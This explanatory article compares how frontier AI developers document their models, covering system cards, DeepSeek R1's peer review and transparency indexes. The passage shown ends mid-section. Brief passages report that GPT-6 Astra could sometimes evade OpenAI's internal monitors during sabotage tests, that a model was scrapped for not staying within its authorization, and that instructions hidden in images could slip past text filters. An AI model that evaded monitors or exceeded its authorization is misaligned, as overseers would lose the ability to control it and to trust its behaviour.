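# Frontier AI models released without peer-reviewed papers: what outsiders can learn and test

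## What is published when a frontier model is released?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. The best known in late 2026 are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Nearly all frontier models are multimodal, meaning they take in or produce more than one kind of data. Google's Gemini 4 models accept text, images, audio, video and PDF files, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reads text and images and answers in text, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a technology blog's round-up of that month's launches.

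Companies release frontier models as products and publish a set of documents with each launch. Most people outside the company have few other sources on how the developer built and tested the model. Hardly any of these documents go through peer review, in which a journal or conference picks independent experts to examine a paper before accepting it. The best-known exception is a paper that *Nature* published in 2025 on R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

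### Access, snapshots and safeguards

Most people use frontier models through products such as ChatGPT. Programmers more often use an API (application programming interface), a paid connection through which their software sends requests to a model on the company's computers. Either way, the company keeps the weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Some developers let anyone download the weights, so a university or a hobbyist can run the model, alter it and keep it for good. None of the eight models in TecAdmin's list for November 2026 was released with downloadable weights.

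The developer of a model behind an API also decides how long outsiders can use it. They can repeat a test on a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model, only while the developer keeps it available. Anthropic's identifier for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, ends in the date 20250929 and refers to one snapshot. TecAdmin gave 30 November 2026 as that snapshot's retirement date, and 11 December as the date OpenAI would shut down GPT-5 and o3.

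Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor how people use the models. They can also release the same underlying model with two sets of these safeguards, as Anthropic did on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has looser ones and is for organisations that pass a vetting programme. When Fable's filters block a hacking request, the user gets an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Outsiders who test Fable on security questions may therefore be measuring Opus 4.8's answers.

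Much of what developers publish is benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, so people can use it to compare models. FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, is a set of research-level mathematics problems, and OpenAI claimed 98% on it in the launch post *GPT-6 Astra*.

### The documents and who stands behind them

| Document | Who writes it | Who checks it beforehand | When it appears |
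|---|---|---|---|
| Launch post | The developer, mainly for customers | The developer | Release day |
| Model card | The developer | The developer | Usually release day |
| System card | The developer, often with sections on outside tests | The developer; outside testers answer only for their own results | Usually release day, with later revisions |
| Technical report | The developer's researchers | The developer | Release day or some time after |
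| Preprint | Any researchers, inside or outside the company | Moderators of a public server, who screen it but do not referee it | Whenever the authors post it |
| Peer-reviewed paper | Any researchers | Independent experts whom a journal or conference picks | Usually months after submission |

A model card is a developer's account of a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is longer and also covers the safeguards and the risk assessment of the model as people will use it. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page includes both kinds. It has a model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images, system cards for the image generator ChatGPT Images 2.6 and for GPT-6 Cyber, and several addenda, one of which adds a later model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to the card for GPT-6 Astra. The labels are not standardised, and one company's model card may cover what another company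 puts in its system card.

A reader's impression of a model depends partly on which document they read. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and described it in the launch post as the smartest and best-aligned model in the world. The opening chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports good news about alignment, but adds that the model has become harder to monitor. Astra has more control over its written chain of thought than its predecessor, and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when the company's testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. OpenAI also published this chapter separately, almost word for word, as a seven-point *Safety overview* (2026).

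Cards also change after publication. On 22 September, nineteen days after release, OpenAI replaced Astra's scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, because it had misconfigured the original runs. It had already rewritten part of the alignment chapter on 9 September and removed a comparison plot that it thought confusing. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after the launch in June, fixing figures that carried the wrong model's name and a benchmark entry with the wrong effort setting. Both companies, to their credit, log these changes. But a score that circulated in launch week may no longer be the developer's own figure, so anyone who quotes a card needs to give the date of the version.

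Anthropic also publishes a report that is not tied to a single launch. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers both released and unreleased models and explains, claim by claim, why Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misaligned models unlikely. Unusually, Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviews the assessment near the end of the report.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4V

*Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a peer-reviewed conference paper published in 2019 by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, originally proposed the model card as a document of one or two pages. It had nine headings, including intended use, training data, evaluation data and ethical considerations. The paper gave example cards for a classifier that detects smiles in photographs and another that scores online comments for toxicity. The main purpose was to break test results down by group,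 such as age or sex, so that a buyer could see for whom the model worked badly. By June 2026, the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had reached 319 pages, according to the LessWrong commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

In 2020 OpenAI still described its largest model, GPT-3, in a research paper. Tom Brown and colleagues posted *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* as a preprint in May and presented it in December at NeurIPS, a major peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. They gave the model's size (175 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights), its architecture, the computation used in training, and a table of data sources with the share of each. They identified two of those sources only as "Books1" and "Books2", and OpenAI did not release the weights. OpenAI opened the model to selected API customers in June, before peer review was complete.

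When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it disclosed less about how the model was built than it had for earlier models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* has about a hundred pages of exam results, benchmark scores and safety work. About sixty of those pages are a system card, which draws on tests of the model by more than fifty outside experts. OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and that its training data included both public and licensed material. It withheld the model's size and further details of the architecture, as well as the hardware, the amount of computation used in training, how the dataset was built and the training method.

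The report announced that GPT-4 could take images as input, but OpenAI did not release that feature to the general public until six months later, in September 2023, when it also published a separate *GPT-4V(ision) System Card*. Image input had brought new problems, since a user could ask the model to identify a stranger from a photograph, or hide a forbidden instruction inside an image where a text filter would miss it. Outside testers found the model's readings of medical scans inconsistent, and OpenAI wrote that nobody should rely on it for medical purposes. Three years later, image input is routine and gets far less space. The vision section of the GPT-6 Astra card takes up less than a page, with a short description of tests that pair images with disallowed requests, a table of scores, and a remark that a decline in the "hate" category was not statistically significant.

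### Why OpenAI stopped publishing the details

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for withholding technical details. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that week that competition was the more pressing reason, since GPT-4 had taken a great deal of work and many companies wanted to build the same thing. He said safety would matter more later, as models became capable enough for people to do serious harm with them. He added that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly in its early years. OpenAI also promised to give further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

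Critics responded within days. Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI objected that nobody can judge where a model should not be used without knowing what biases it got from its training data. William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, accepted that companies keep secrets, but objected that this ninety-odd-page paper looked like science while leaving out what another scientist would need. *The Verge* suggested that a company might withhold details of its training data to avoid copyright suits. Sutskever did not respond when the reporter asked whether the data contained pirated material.

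Falcon's complaint has held up well. The safety argument is harder to judge. It makes most sense for training recipes, because a published recipe helps anyone who wants to build a model of the same strength, including careless or hostile developers. It makes less sense for a parameter count alone, which might help a rival plan a training run but would be almost useless for planning a crime. Developers in 2026 write at great length about how dangerous their models could be but still leave out their size, which looks more like commercial secrecy than caution.

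### One release in full: GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026

OpenAI's newest flagship at the end of 2026 is GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released on 17 November. It had scrapped the previous update, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

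OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, presents two models, Astra for the hardest projects and the cheaper Sol for everyday work. Most of the post covers office documents, computer use, coding and price. It has one section on cybersecurity and one on safety and alignment.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out the same day as a website and a PDF, and also covers both models. Its chapters run from training data and internal use to the "preparedness assessment". OpenAI uses this term for tests of whether a model could help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or building better AI. Turner (2026) noted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that the biology evaluations alone fill pages 7 to 22.

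Outsiders supplied parts of that assessment. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists SecureBio and Sequitur Research for biology, and the firm Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, for cybersecurity. OpenAI found little progress since GPT-6 Astra on its own biology tests, but Sequitur reported large improvements and SecureBio a mixture of gains and losses. Company and outside tests can appear together, so readers need to check whose test each one is. Turner quotes the descriptions of two new tests that OpenAI ran itself, Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench, next to a simulated laboratory exercise that belongs to Sequitur. OpenAI also graded Bio-Probe, though its questions came from outsiders and use 21 unpublished results from seven academics.

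The share of a card that comes from outside testers is easier to measure for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI names some of them in the card's table of contents. In the first 70 pages, before the preparedness chapter, the sections headed with an outside evaluator's name (two by AISI, one by the research group Apollo Research) take up three or four pages. A few other outside tests, such as the security firm Gray Swan's work on malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files, appear in OpenAI's own sections.

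Two of the outside testers of GPT-6.2 Astra also published their own accounts. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which summarizes a longer technical report, appeared on 2 December, fifteen days after the launch. SecureBio had received access on 26 October and delivered its final findings to OpenAI on 13 November. An early variant of the model, tested with the separate biology filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help getting past screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI sent a variant that refused all such requests.

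AISI described its cyber tests in a blog post. Engadget reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no 2026 model to break into, and that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all twelve attempts. AISI tested the model without the public version's cyber safeguards, so the result measures the model's ability rather than what an ordinary customer can get it to do.

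None of these documents went through a journal or a conference, and they lack the description of the model itself that a reader in 2020 would have expected. The chapter on data and training in the GPT-6 Astra card is three paragraphs long. In it, OpenAI says that it trained the model on "diverse datasets", filtered them, partly to reduce personal information, and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before it answers. It gives no parameter count, list of sources or figure for computation. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, but the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* lists the models' parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

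## What would peer review add, and what would it miss?

R1, a model from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, is a useful test case because the public saw the same work before and after peer review. DeepSeek released the model in January 2025 with downloadable weights and a preprint. The reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* on 17 September with a file on the review.

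R1 was unusual among the models people were using in 2025 because it had gone through peer review. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), which Scientific American reprinted from *Nature*'s own news pages, says R1 is probably the first major language model to do so. That claim is too strong, since OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 passed review at NeurIPS in 2020.

### What changed in the R1 paper

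Most of the paper explains how DeepSeek trained the model, in much more detail than the three paragraphs on training in the GPT-6 Astra card. Another lab with enough computers can try the method. DeepSeek started from its existing base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, and used only reinforcement learning to turn it into an experimental version called R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded each answer for a correct result and for keeping to the required format. Training then favoured the answers that scored above the mean reward for their group of 16. An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus that mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps, with 32 questions in each. To make R1 itself, it added written examples and further training for helpfulness and harmlessness.

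Scientific American reported that DeepSeek responded to the referees' comments by describing its model in less human terms and clarifying technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety.

On data, the paper's supplement states that the base model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages and e-books. It also explains how DeepSeek tried to keep test questions out of the training data. The company deleted any text that shared a sequence of ten words or word-pieces with a test question or its solution, which removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. DeepSeek admits that this filter cannot catch a question that someone has paraphrased, so benchmarks from before 2024 may suffer from contamination. Launch posts rarely volunteer that sort of thing. (*Nature* publishes supplements unedited, and another sentence in this one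 announces that DeepSeek "did the data contamination in pre-training".)

The supplement also has a long safety report with results on six public benchmarks. DeepSeek took four sets of scores from Stanford's HELM leaderboard in April 2025 and produced the other two itself, so at least some of this material is newer than the preprint. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o on five benchmarks, and both models averaged 96% across those five. On the sixth, HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, R1 scored 35% and GPT-4o scored 73%.

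With DeepSeek's "risk control system" switched on, R1's HarmBench score rose to 89%. This system matches conversations against a list of keywords and sends the suspicious ones to a second model for review. DeepSeek runs it on its own service, but people who download the weights get the model without it and would have to build their own. Comparing R1's score without the system to GPT-4o's is a little unfair to R1, because GPT-4o's score includes any filters that OpenAI uses. DeepSeek also attributes much of the gap to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. The main text calls R1's own safety "moderate" and comparable with GPT-4o's, which is generous for HarmBench but reasonable for the other five benchmarks. Readers can check this summary against the published scores.

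The supplement also gave the training cost for the first time. DeepSeek put it at $294,000, based on 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Readers can check some of the arithmetic, since 512 chips running for 198 hours comes to the 101,000 hours that DeepSeek lists for R1-Zero, but they can't check the hours themselves. The total leaves out the base model, which cost about $6 million, and the cost table has no line for DeepSeek's earlier trial runs with a smaller model on other chips. Claims that DeepSeek made R1 for $300,000, including the one under Scientific American's headline, refer only to the last stage of the work.

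### The question of copying from OpenAI

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. It acknowledges in the supplement that some web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but says it did not include this material intentionally.

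DeepSeek did not publish the training data, so readers have to take its denial on trust. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the model-hosting company Hugging Face and one of the referees, told *Nature*'s reporter that he could not be completely sure. He put more weight on other labs' attempts to replicate DeepSeek's recipe, which suggested that it worked well enough without OpenAI's examples. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, thought the denial was as convincing as any publication could make it. That seems right, but it is modest praise. The review got DeepSeek to make a specific statement on the record, but the replication attempts were better evidence that the statement was true.

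### An "aha moment" that survived review

The effort to make the paper describe the model in less human terms only partly succeeded. The published version still has a table about an "aha moment", in which a partly trained R1-Zero wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." partway through an algebra problem and went back over it. Guo and colleagues present this as a distinct change in how the model reasons, and as a sign of "the power and beauty" of reinforcement learning. They also attribute the steady growth in the model's thinking time to "intrinsic adaptation" alone.

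The evidence for the sudden change is that R1-Zero began to use the word "wait" much more often, with large spikes after step 8,000 of training. But according to the methods section, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of the model's answers at around step 8,200, which made answers much longer. Longer answers have room for more of every word, so part of the sudden change may come from a setting that DeepSeek's engineers altered by hand.

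The claim is still in the paper after peer review. Readers can question it only because the paper gives the training settings step by step, which the GPT-6 Astra card does not.

### Who marks the homework?

A *Nature* editorial on the R1 paper argued that AI developers should not mark their own homework. Developers produce most benchmark scores themselves. They pick the tests, choose the settings, run the model and decide which results go into the launch post, and a lot of money depends on the outcome. A referee is supposed to have no stake in the result, and an editor, unlike a blogger or a rival, can refuse to publish until the developer has answered the referees.

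But peer review does not make the testing independent. DeepSeek ran most of R1's benchmark tests itself, and the referees read about them afterwards. The main exceptions are the HELM safety scores and a ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on anonymous answers from two models. DeepSeek copied the scores for R1's strongest rival, OpenAI's o1, from OpenAI's own reports because the o1 service is hard to reach from mainland China. On AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, R1 got 79.8% in DeepSeek's test and o1 got 79.2% in OpenAI's.

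Referees can still insist that a paper claim no more than such a table supports. The AIME gap, for example, is far too small to show that R1 is better, and DeepSeek says only that the two models are on a par in mathematics. Referees can also ask for the prompts and settings, and the supplement has fifteen tables of them. But they can't tell from a manuscript whether they would get 79.8% if they ran the test themselves.

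### Late, fixed and somewhat random

Referees seldom run the model they are reviewing. R1's referees could have tried, since its weights were public, but R1 is built on a model with 671 billion parameters, and running a model that size takes a cluster of expensive chips. To test a model behind an API, referees would need the developer to keep the right snapshot available throughout the review.

Peer review may end long after a model is released. R1's peer-reviewed paper came out eight months after the model, and by then people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face alone. If the model had been dangerous, a referee's objection in the summer of 2025 would have come too late to help. The delay matters more now that developers release models faster. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in under eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026, so a review of GPT-6 Astra as slow as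 R1's would have ended long after most users had moved on.

A paper also describes only one version of a model. The Chatbot Arena ranking in the supplement dates from 24 January 2025, within a week of R1's release, although the site updates its rankings as votes come in. The paper also lists R1's weaknesses, such as its inability to use search engines or calculators, and predicts that the next version will fix them. The paper may therefore not describe what DeepSeek later offers under the same name.

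Review can also be inconsistent. Most AI papers go to conferences rather than to *Nature*, and submissions have grown enormously. NeurIPS received 1,678 in 2014 and 17,491 in 2024, according to *The AI Imperative* (Wei, Holt and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites earlier work by other researchers in which up to 23% of acceptance decisions could flip depending on who reviewed the submission. Wei, Holt and colleagues want conferences to use AI to help with reviewing, which gives them a reason to emphasize the problems with peer review, but they did not produce the 23% figure themselves.

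I would take 23% to be worse than it sounds, if one reads it as the rate at which two panels disagree.

 

If each panel accepts a quarter of the submissions and the two disagree about 23% of them, each rejects nearly half of the papers that the other accepts. Wei and colleagues also found that most reviewers at ICLR, another large conference, did not respond after authors replied to their criticisms. R1's referees evidently got more out of DeepSeek than that, but a developer that sent its paper to a conference might get three busy reviewers and no real discussion.

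### A published critique of the R1 paper

A researcher in AI governance soon published a critical review of the R1 paper in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* and explained the reasons in a blog post, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*. The critic admires R1's technical achievement but thinks the paper's treatment of data, safety and accountability falls short of the standards for a major scientific report.

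The complaint about data is the most convincing. The supplement gives the number of mathematics problems and pieces of code that DeepSeek used, but the critic could not find out where the data came from, how DeepSeek had collected it, or whether it raised bias or copyright problems. The critic compares this to a chemistry paper that leaves out the reagents. Stanford CRFM gives DeepSeek a low transparency score despite its open weights, and its *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes a company statement about using licensed third-party data as well as public internet data. That is hard to reconcile with the statement that the base model learned only from web pages and e-books, unless the two statements are about different models.

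The critic also objects that the safety tests put a fixed set of questions to the model, whereas real attackers keep changing their approach. This is partly fair. The supplement does have a section on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, and Guo and colleagues warn that a jailbroken R1 could produce workable plans for making explosives. They add that users could remove its protections by training it further. But a table of jailbreak results can't replace testing by a determined person who has a week to try different attacks.

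The third complaint is that the paper never discusses who is responsible when the model produces something harmful. That is true, though it seems a lot to ask of a paper about a training method, and courts and legislators will have to decide that question whatever the authors write. In the formal review, the critic also questions the claims of novelty and low cost, as well as the peer review itself. The critic recommends standard documentation for datasets, multidisciplinary ethics review, and independent audits. The blog post mentions no reply from DeepSeek or *Nature*.

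### Do detailed cards and open preprints do the same job?

A developer could reasonably argue that it doesn't need journals. Its system card comes out on release day, when people are deciding whether to use the model, and may be several times as long as R1's 83-page supplement. Outside specialists such as the UK AI Security Institute have tested some models before release, which referees hardly ever do. Thousands of people then read the card and publicly point out its mistakes, and the developer can correct it within weeks, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores.

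R1's history gives this argument some support. Other labs began trying out DeepSeek's recipe without waiting for the *Nature* paper. On the day that paper appeared, Sun told *Nature*'s reporter that almost all the reinforcement learning work on language models in 2025 might owe something to R1. Any such influence had come from the preprint and the weights.

Yet the preprint had been public for eight months, with far more readers than any journal could supply, and the training cost and the clarifications about data and safety appeared only in the reviewed version. Readers can ask a company for such details, but the company can ignore them, whereas referees can make an answer a condition of publication. A system card gives outsiders no such power, because the company that writes it also decides when it is finished. The outside testers in a card have some influence, but they are responsible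 only for their own tests and have no say over the other three hundred pages.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to avoid peer review than it looks. *Nature* accepted the R1 paper with samples of the training data rather than the whole dataset, so a developer can evidently pass review while withholding a good deal. It is much less certain that a journal would accept a paper that also withheld the model's size and architecture, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Tunstall called R1's review "a very welcome precedent", and Sun said that other firms should do the same.

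The biggest American developers have not accepted the invitation for their flagship launches. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 without a peer-reviewed paper, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 without one too. At the end of 2026, R1 is still the best-known model to have passed peer review, though a less prominent one may have passed since.

### Questions for a referee and questions for a tester

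Peer review works best on questions that an expert can answer by reading carefully. But many questions people ask about frontier models require running the model or inspecting the training data.

| Question | What a referee can judge from the manuscript | What it takes to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Is the training method clear? | Whether another lab would know what to do | A lab that tries it |
| Do the conclusions follow from the results? | Most of this | Sometimes an extra experiment |
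| Are the benchmark scores right? | Whether the procedure is sensible | A rerun on the same snapshot with the same settings |
| Had the model seen the test questions? | Whether the filter was reasonable | The training data, or new questions |
| Did the developer train on a rival's outputs? | Whether the denial is specific and plausible | The training data and records |
| Can a determined attacker get past the safeguards? | Whether the developer tried some known attacks | People who attack the model as users will get it |
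| Does the model on sale today behave as described? | Nothing | Tests of the current version |

The two kinds of work also catch different mistakes. A referee reading only the system card could not have found the weak refusals that SecureBio reported in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra. But a tester who only sends questions to a finished model would never learn that its developer had doubled the answer length at step 8,200. Sun and her colleagues tested R1 on scientific tasks such as analysing data, and found that it was among the best models at balancing ability against cost, though not the most accurate. They didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation, because anyone can download R1.

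## How much do model cards and system cards tell an outsider?

System cards have grown to hundreds of pages but can still omit details a reader needs. Researchers have tried to measure how much developers disclose, usually by listing questions and checking which ones they can answer from a company's documents. These scores measure only disclosure, so a developer that fully describes a badly designed test will score higher than one that runs an excellent test but publishes only the result.

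### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known measure of transparency covers whole companies rather than single cards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many uses, and they include all frontier models. This was the index's third edition since 2023, and its team comes mainly from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT.

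The indicators fall into three groups. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its tests, risks and safeguards. The last 36, called "downstream", cover who uses the model, what the company forbids, and how it handles misuse. A company gets one point for each indicator if it has disclosed enough, and the definitions are fairly strict. To get the point for a reproducible capability test, for example, a company has to publish both the code and the prompts.

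A company earns one point for publishing its terms of use, which all 13 did, and one for disclosing how much its training data overlaps with its test questions, which none did. Because every point counts the same, the total is little help in judging whether to trust a particular test result. The separate findings are more useful for that.

Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and asked them to report on all 100 indicators. Seven did so, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. For six others, among them Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the team compiled the reports itself from public documents. Two team members then independently scored each of these 13 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. The companies then saw their draft scores and could object, clarify or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points.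 This step probably brought out some new information, but it also means that part of a score reflects how much effort the company put into dealing with the index team.

The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM came first with 95, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), which both sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic was next with 46, followed by Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35) and Meta (31), while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last place with 14. One passage of the paper gives 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but only the higher figures fit the published average. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the index team, lists DeepSeek at 32 and Alibaba at 26, although both let anyone download their models' weights.

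Comparing the frontier developers with IBM is slightly unfair, because IBM has fewer valuable secrets to protect than a company like OpenAI does. IBM told the index team that its Granite 3 8B model had cost about $10 million in total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each got at most 3 of the 34 upstream points, which is consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic left out of their launch documents in 2026.

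### What the index found about test results

The findings on testing matter most to someone reading a card, because test results fill so much of it.

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning those tests | 2 (AI21 Labs and IBM) |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) |
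| Code and prompts for rerunning those tests | 1 (IBM) |
| Evidence of how well the safeguards work | 3 (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) |
| Code and prompts for rerunning the safeguard tests | 0 |

Wan and colleagues think incentives mostly explain the difference between capability and risk results. A good score on a mathematics benchmark helps sell a model, whereas publishing a risk could bring lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic do better on risk results than in the overall ranking. Unlike Google and Meta, they published risk results at launch and named outside parties that had assessed the risks.

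Readers need the missing figure on overlap between training data and test questions to interpret almost every capability score. If a model saw the questions during training, it may be reproducing memorized answers, and a score of 90% is then much weaker evidence of how it would do on new problems. DeepSeek describes its filter in the R1 paper, but the description doesn't show how many test questions got through.

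In 2025, the team scored the companies on their flagship models of that spring, such as OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. The developers may have filled some of the gaps since.

### Did companies really disclose less in 2025?

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The index team announced the latest figure in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), and the finding also appears in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The 2024 and 2025 averages, which differ by 17 points, don't measure the same thing.

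Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The team wrote 55 new ones and made the other 36 by changing, splitting or merging old ones. It also made some indicators harder on purpose. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point by describing its model's abilities in terms as broad as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for.

The set of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new in 2025, and all four scored below the average. For the nine companies that appear in both years, the published scores average about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025. That is a fall of about six points rather than 17, and the harder indicators could account for some of it.

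The team also collected the information differently. All nine of those companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the team had to write the ones for Anthropic and Mistral. The team's reports scored about half as much on average as the companies' own. A company can reveal things in its report that nobody outside could have found. Much of the rise in 2024 also came from such disclosures, since the first edition had used only information that was already public.

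The best evidence of a decline comes from comparing one company's answers to the same question over time. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) and then stopped. Meta first gave the number and type of its chips, and later gave the type and the total hours. Such changes don't always mean that a company became more secretive about the same product. Mistral lost the point for open weights because the team scored the closed Medium 3 instead of the open Mistral 7B.

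Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's summary, 74% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, and 30% did in 2025. It seems likely that several large developers disclosed somewhat less in 2025 than in 2024, but very doubtful that the drop was as big as 17 points.

A 2026 edition would help, especially if the team kept the new indicators, but none seems to have appeared by December 2026. Wan and colleagues expected one and predicted that a European requirement to publish training data summaries would raise the scores.

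### Three reports on chemical and biological tests

To judge whether a particular test result makes sense, somebody has to go through a card one test at a time, which an index of whole companies doesn't do. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for doing this with benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. They call model cards and system cards "model reports".

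STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **The threat.** What misuse does the test relate to, and what score would be worrying or reassuring? The report should include a sample question and answer.
- **The test.** How many questions are there, in what format, and who or what marks the answers?
- **The model.** Which version did the developer test, with which safeguards, and with what prompts and tools?
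- **The score.** What is the average or best result, how uncertain is it, and what happens under other conditions?
- **The comparison.** How do people do on the same test? If nobody has measured that, the report should offer some other point of comparison.
- **The conclusion.** How does the developer get from the scores to a judgement about risk, and what results would have changed that judgement?

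A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion, and only information in the report itself counts. If human expert scores appear in the paper that introduced a benchmark but not in the developer's card, the developer gets no credit for them. The rule is strict because most people reading a card on release day won't look up a dozen academic papers.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these three for being among the most detailed at the time. For most tests, two analysts marked the report separately, though only one did the first marking for Gemini. All three authors then met to settle disagreements and sent the results to the companies' safety teams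 for comment. The three had helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own idea of a good report, and the companies had published their reports before the standard existed.

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and for automatic marking, so Reed and colleagues count 23 overall. For 16 of these, at least one of the three reports met the criterion partly or fully on at least one test, but no single report met that many. The o3 report met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long biological-risk questions. The best result for Opus 4 was 11 of 23, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 5 of 19. These figures also include partly met criteria.

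None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. They all lacked sample questions, a full account of how the testers set up the model, and a clear statement of what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. The lack of sample questions is a particular problem for tests that nobody outside the company has seen. For example, Anthropic's report on Opus 4 covered a private set of 33 questions about bioweapons, but without a sample, readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or work out a plan.

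Other gaps would have been easy to fill. All three companies used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment. Only Google gave margins of error for its result, and it left out the human scores that OpenAI and Anthropic reported.

The missing human scores greatly affected how Google's results looked. Its chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests and showed a modest improvement. Reed and colleagues redrew the chart with published scores from human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the experts on three tests and was close enough on the other three that measurement error might explain the gap. This comparison is also imperfect because, as Reed and colleagues point out, the human virology scores came from a harder version of the test than the one Gemini took.

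### Reading one score closely

The virology result in the o3 report shows how much a reader needs to know to interpret a single number. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59%, the same as its earlier model o1, so there appeared to be no progress on a skill that could help someone trying to make a virus.

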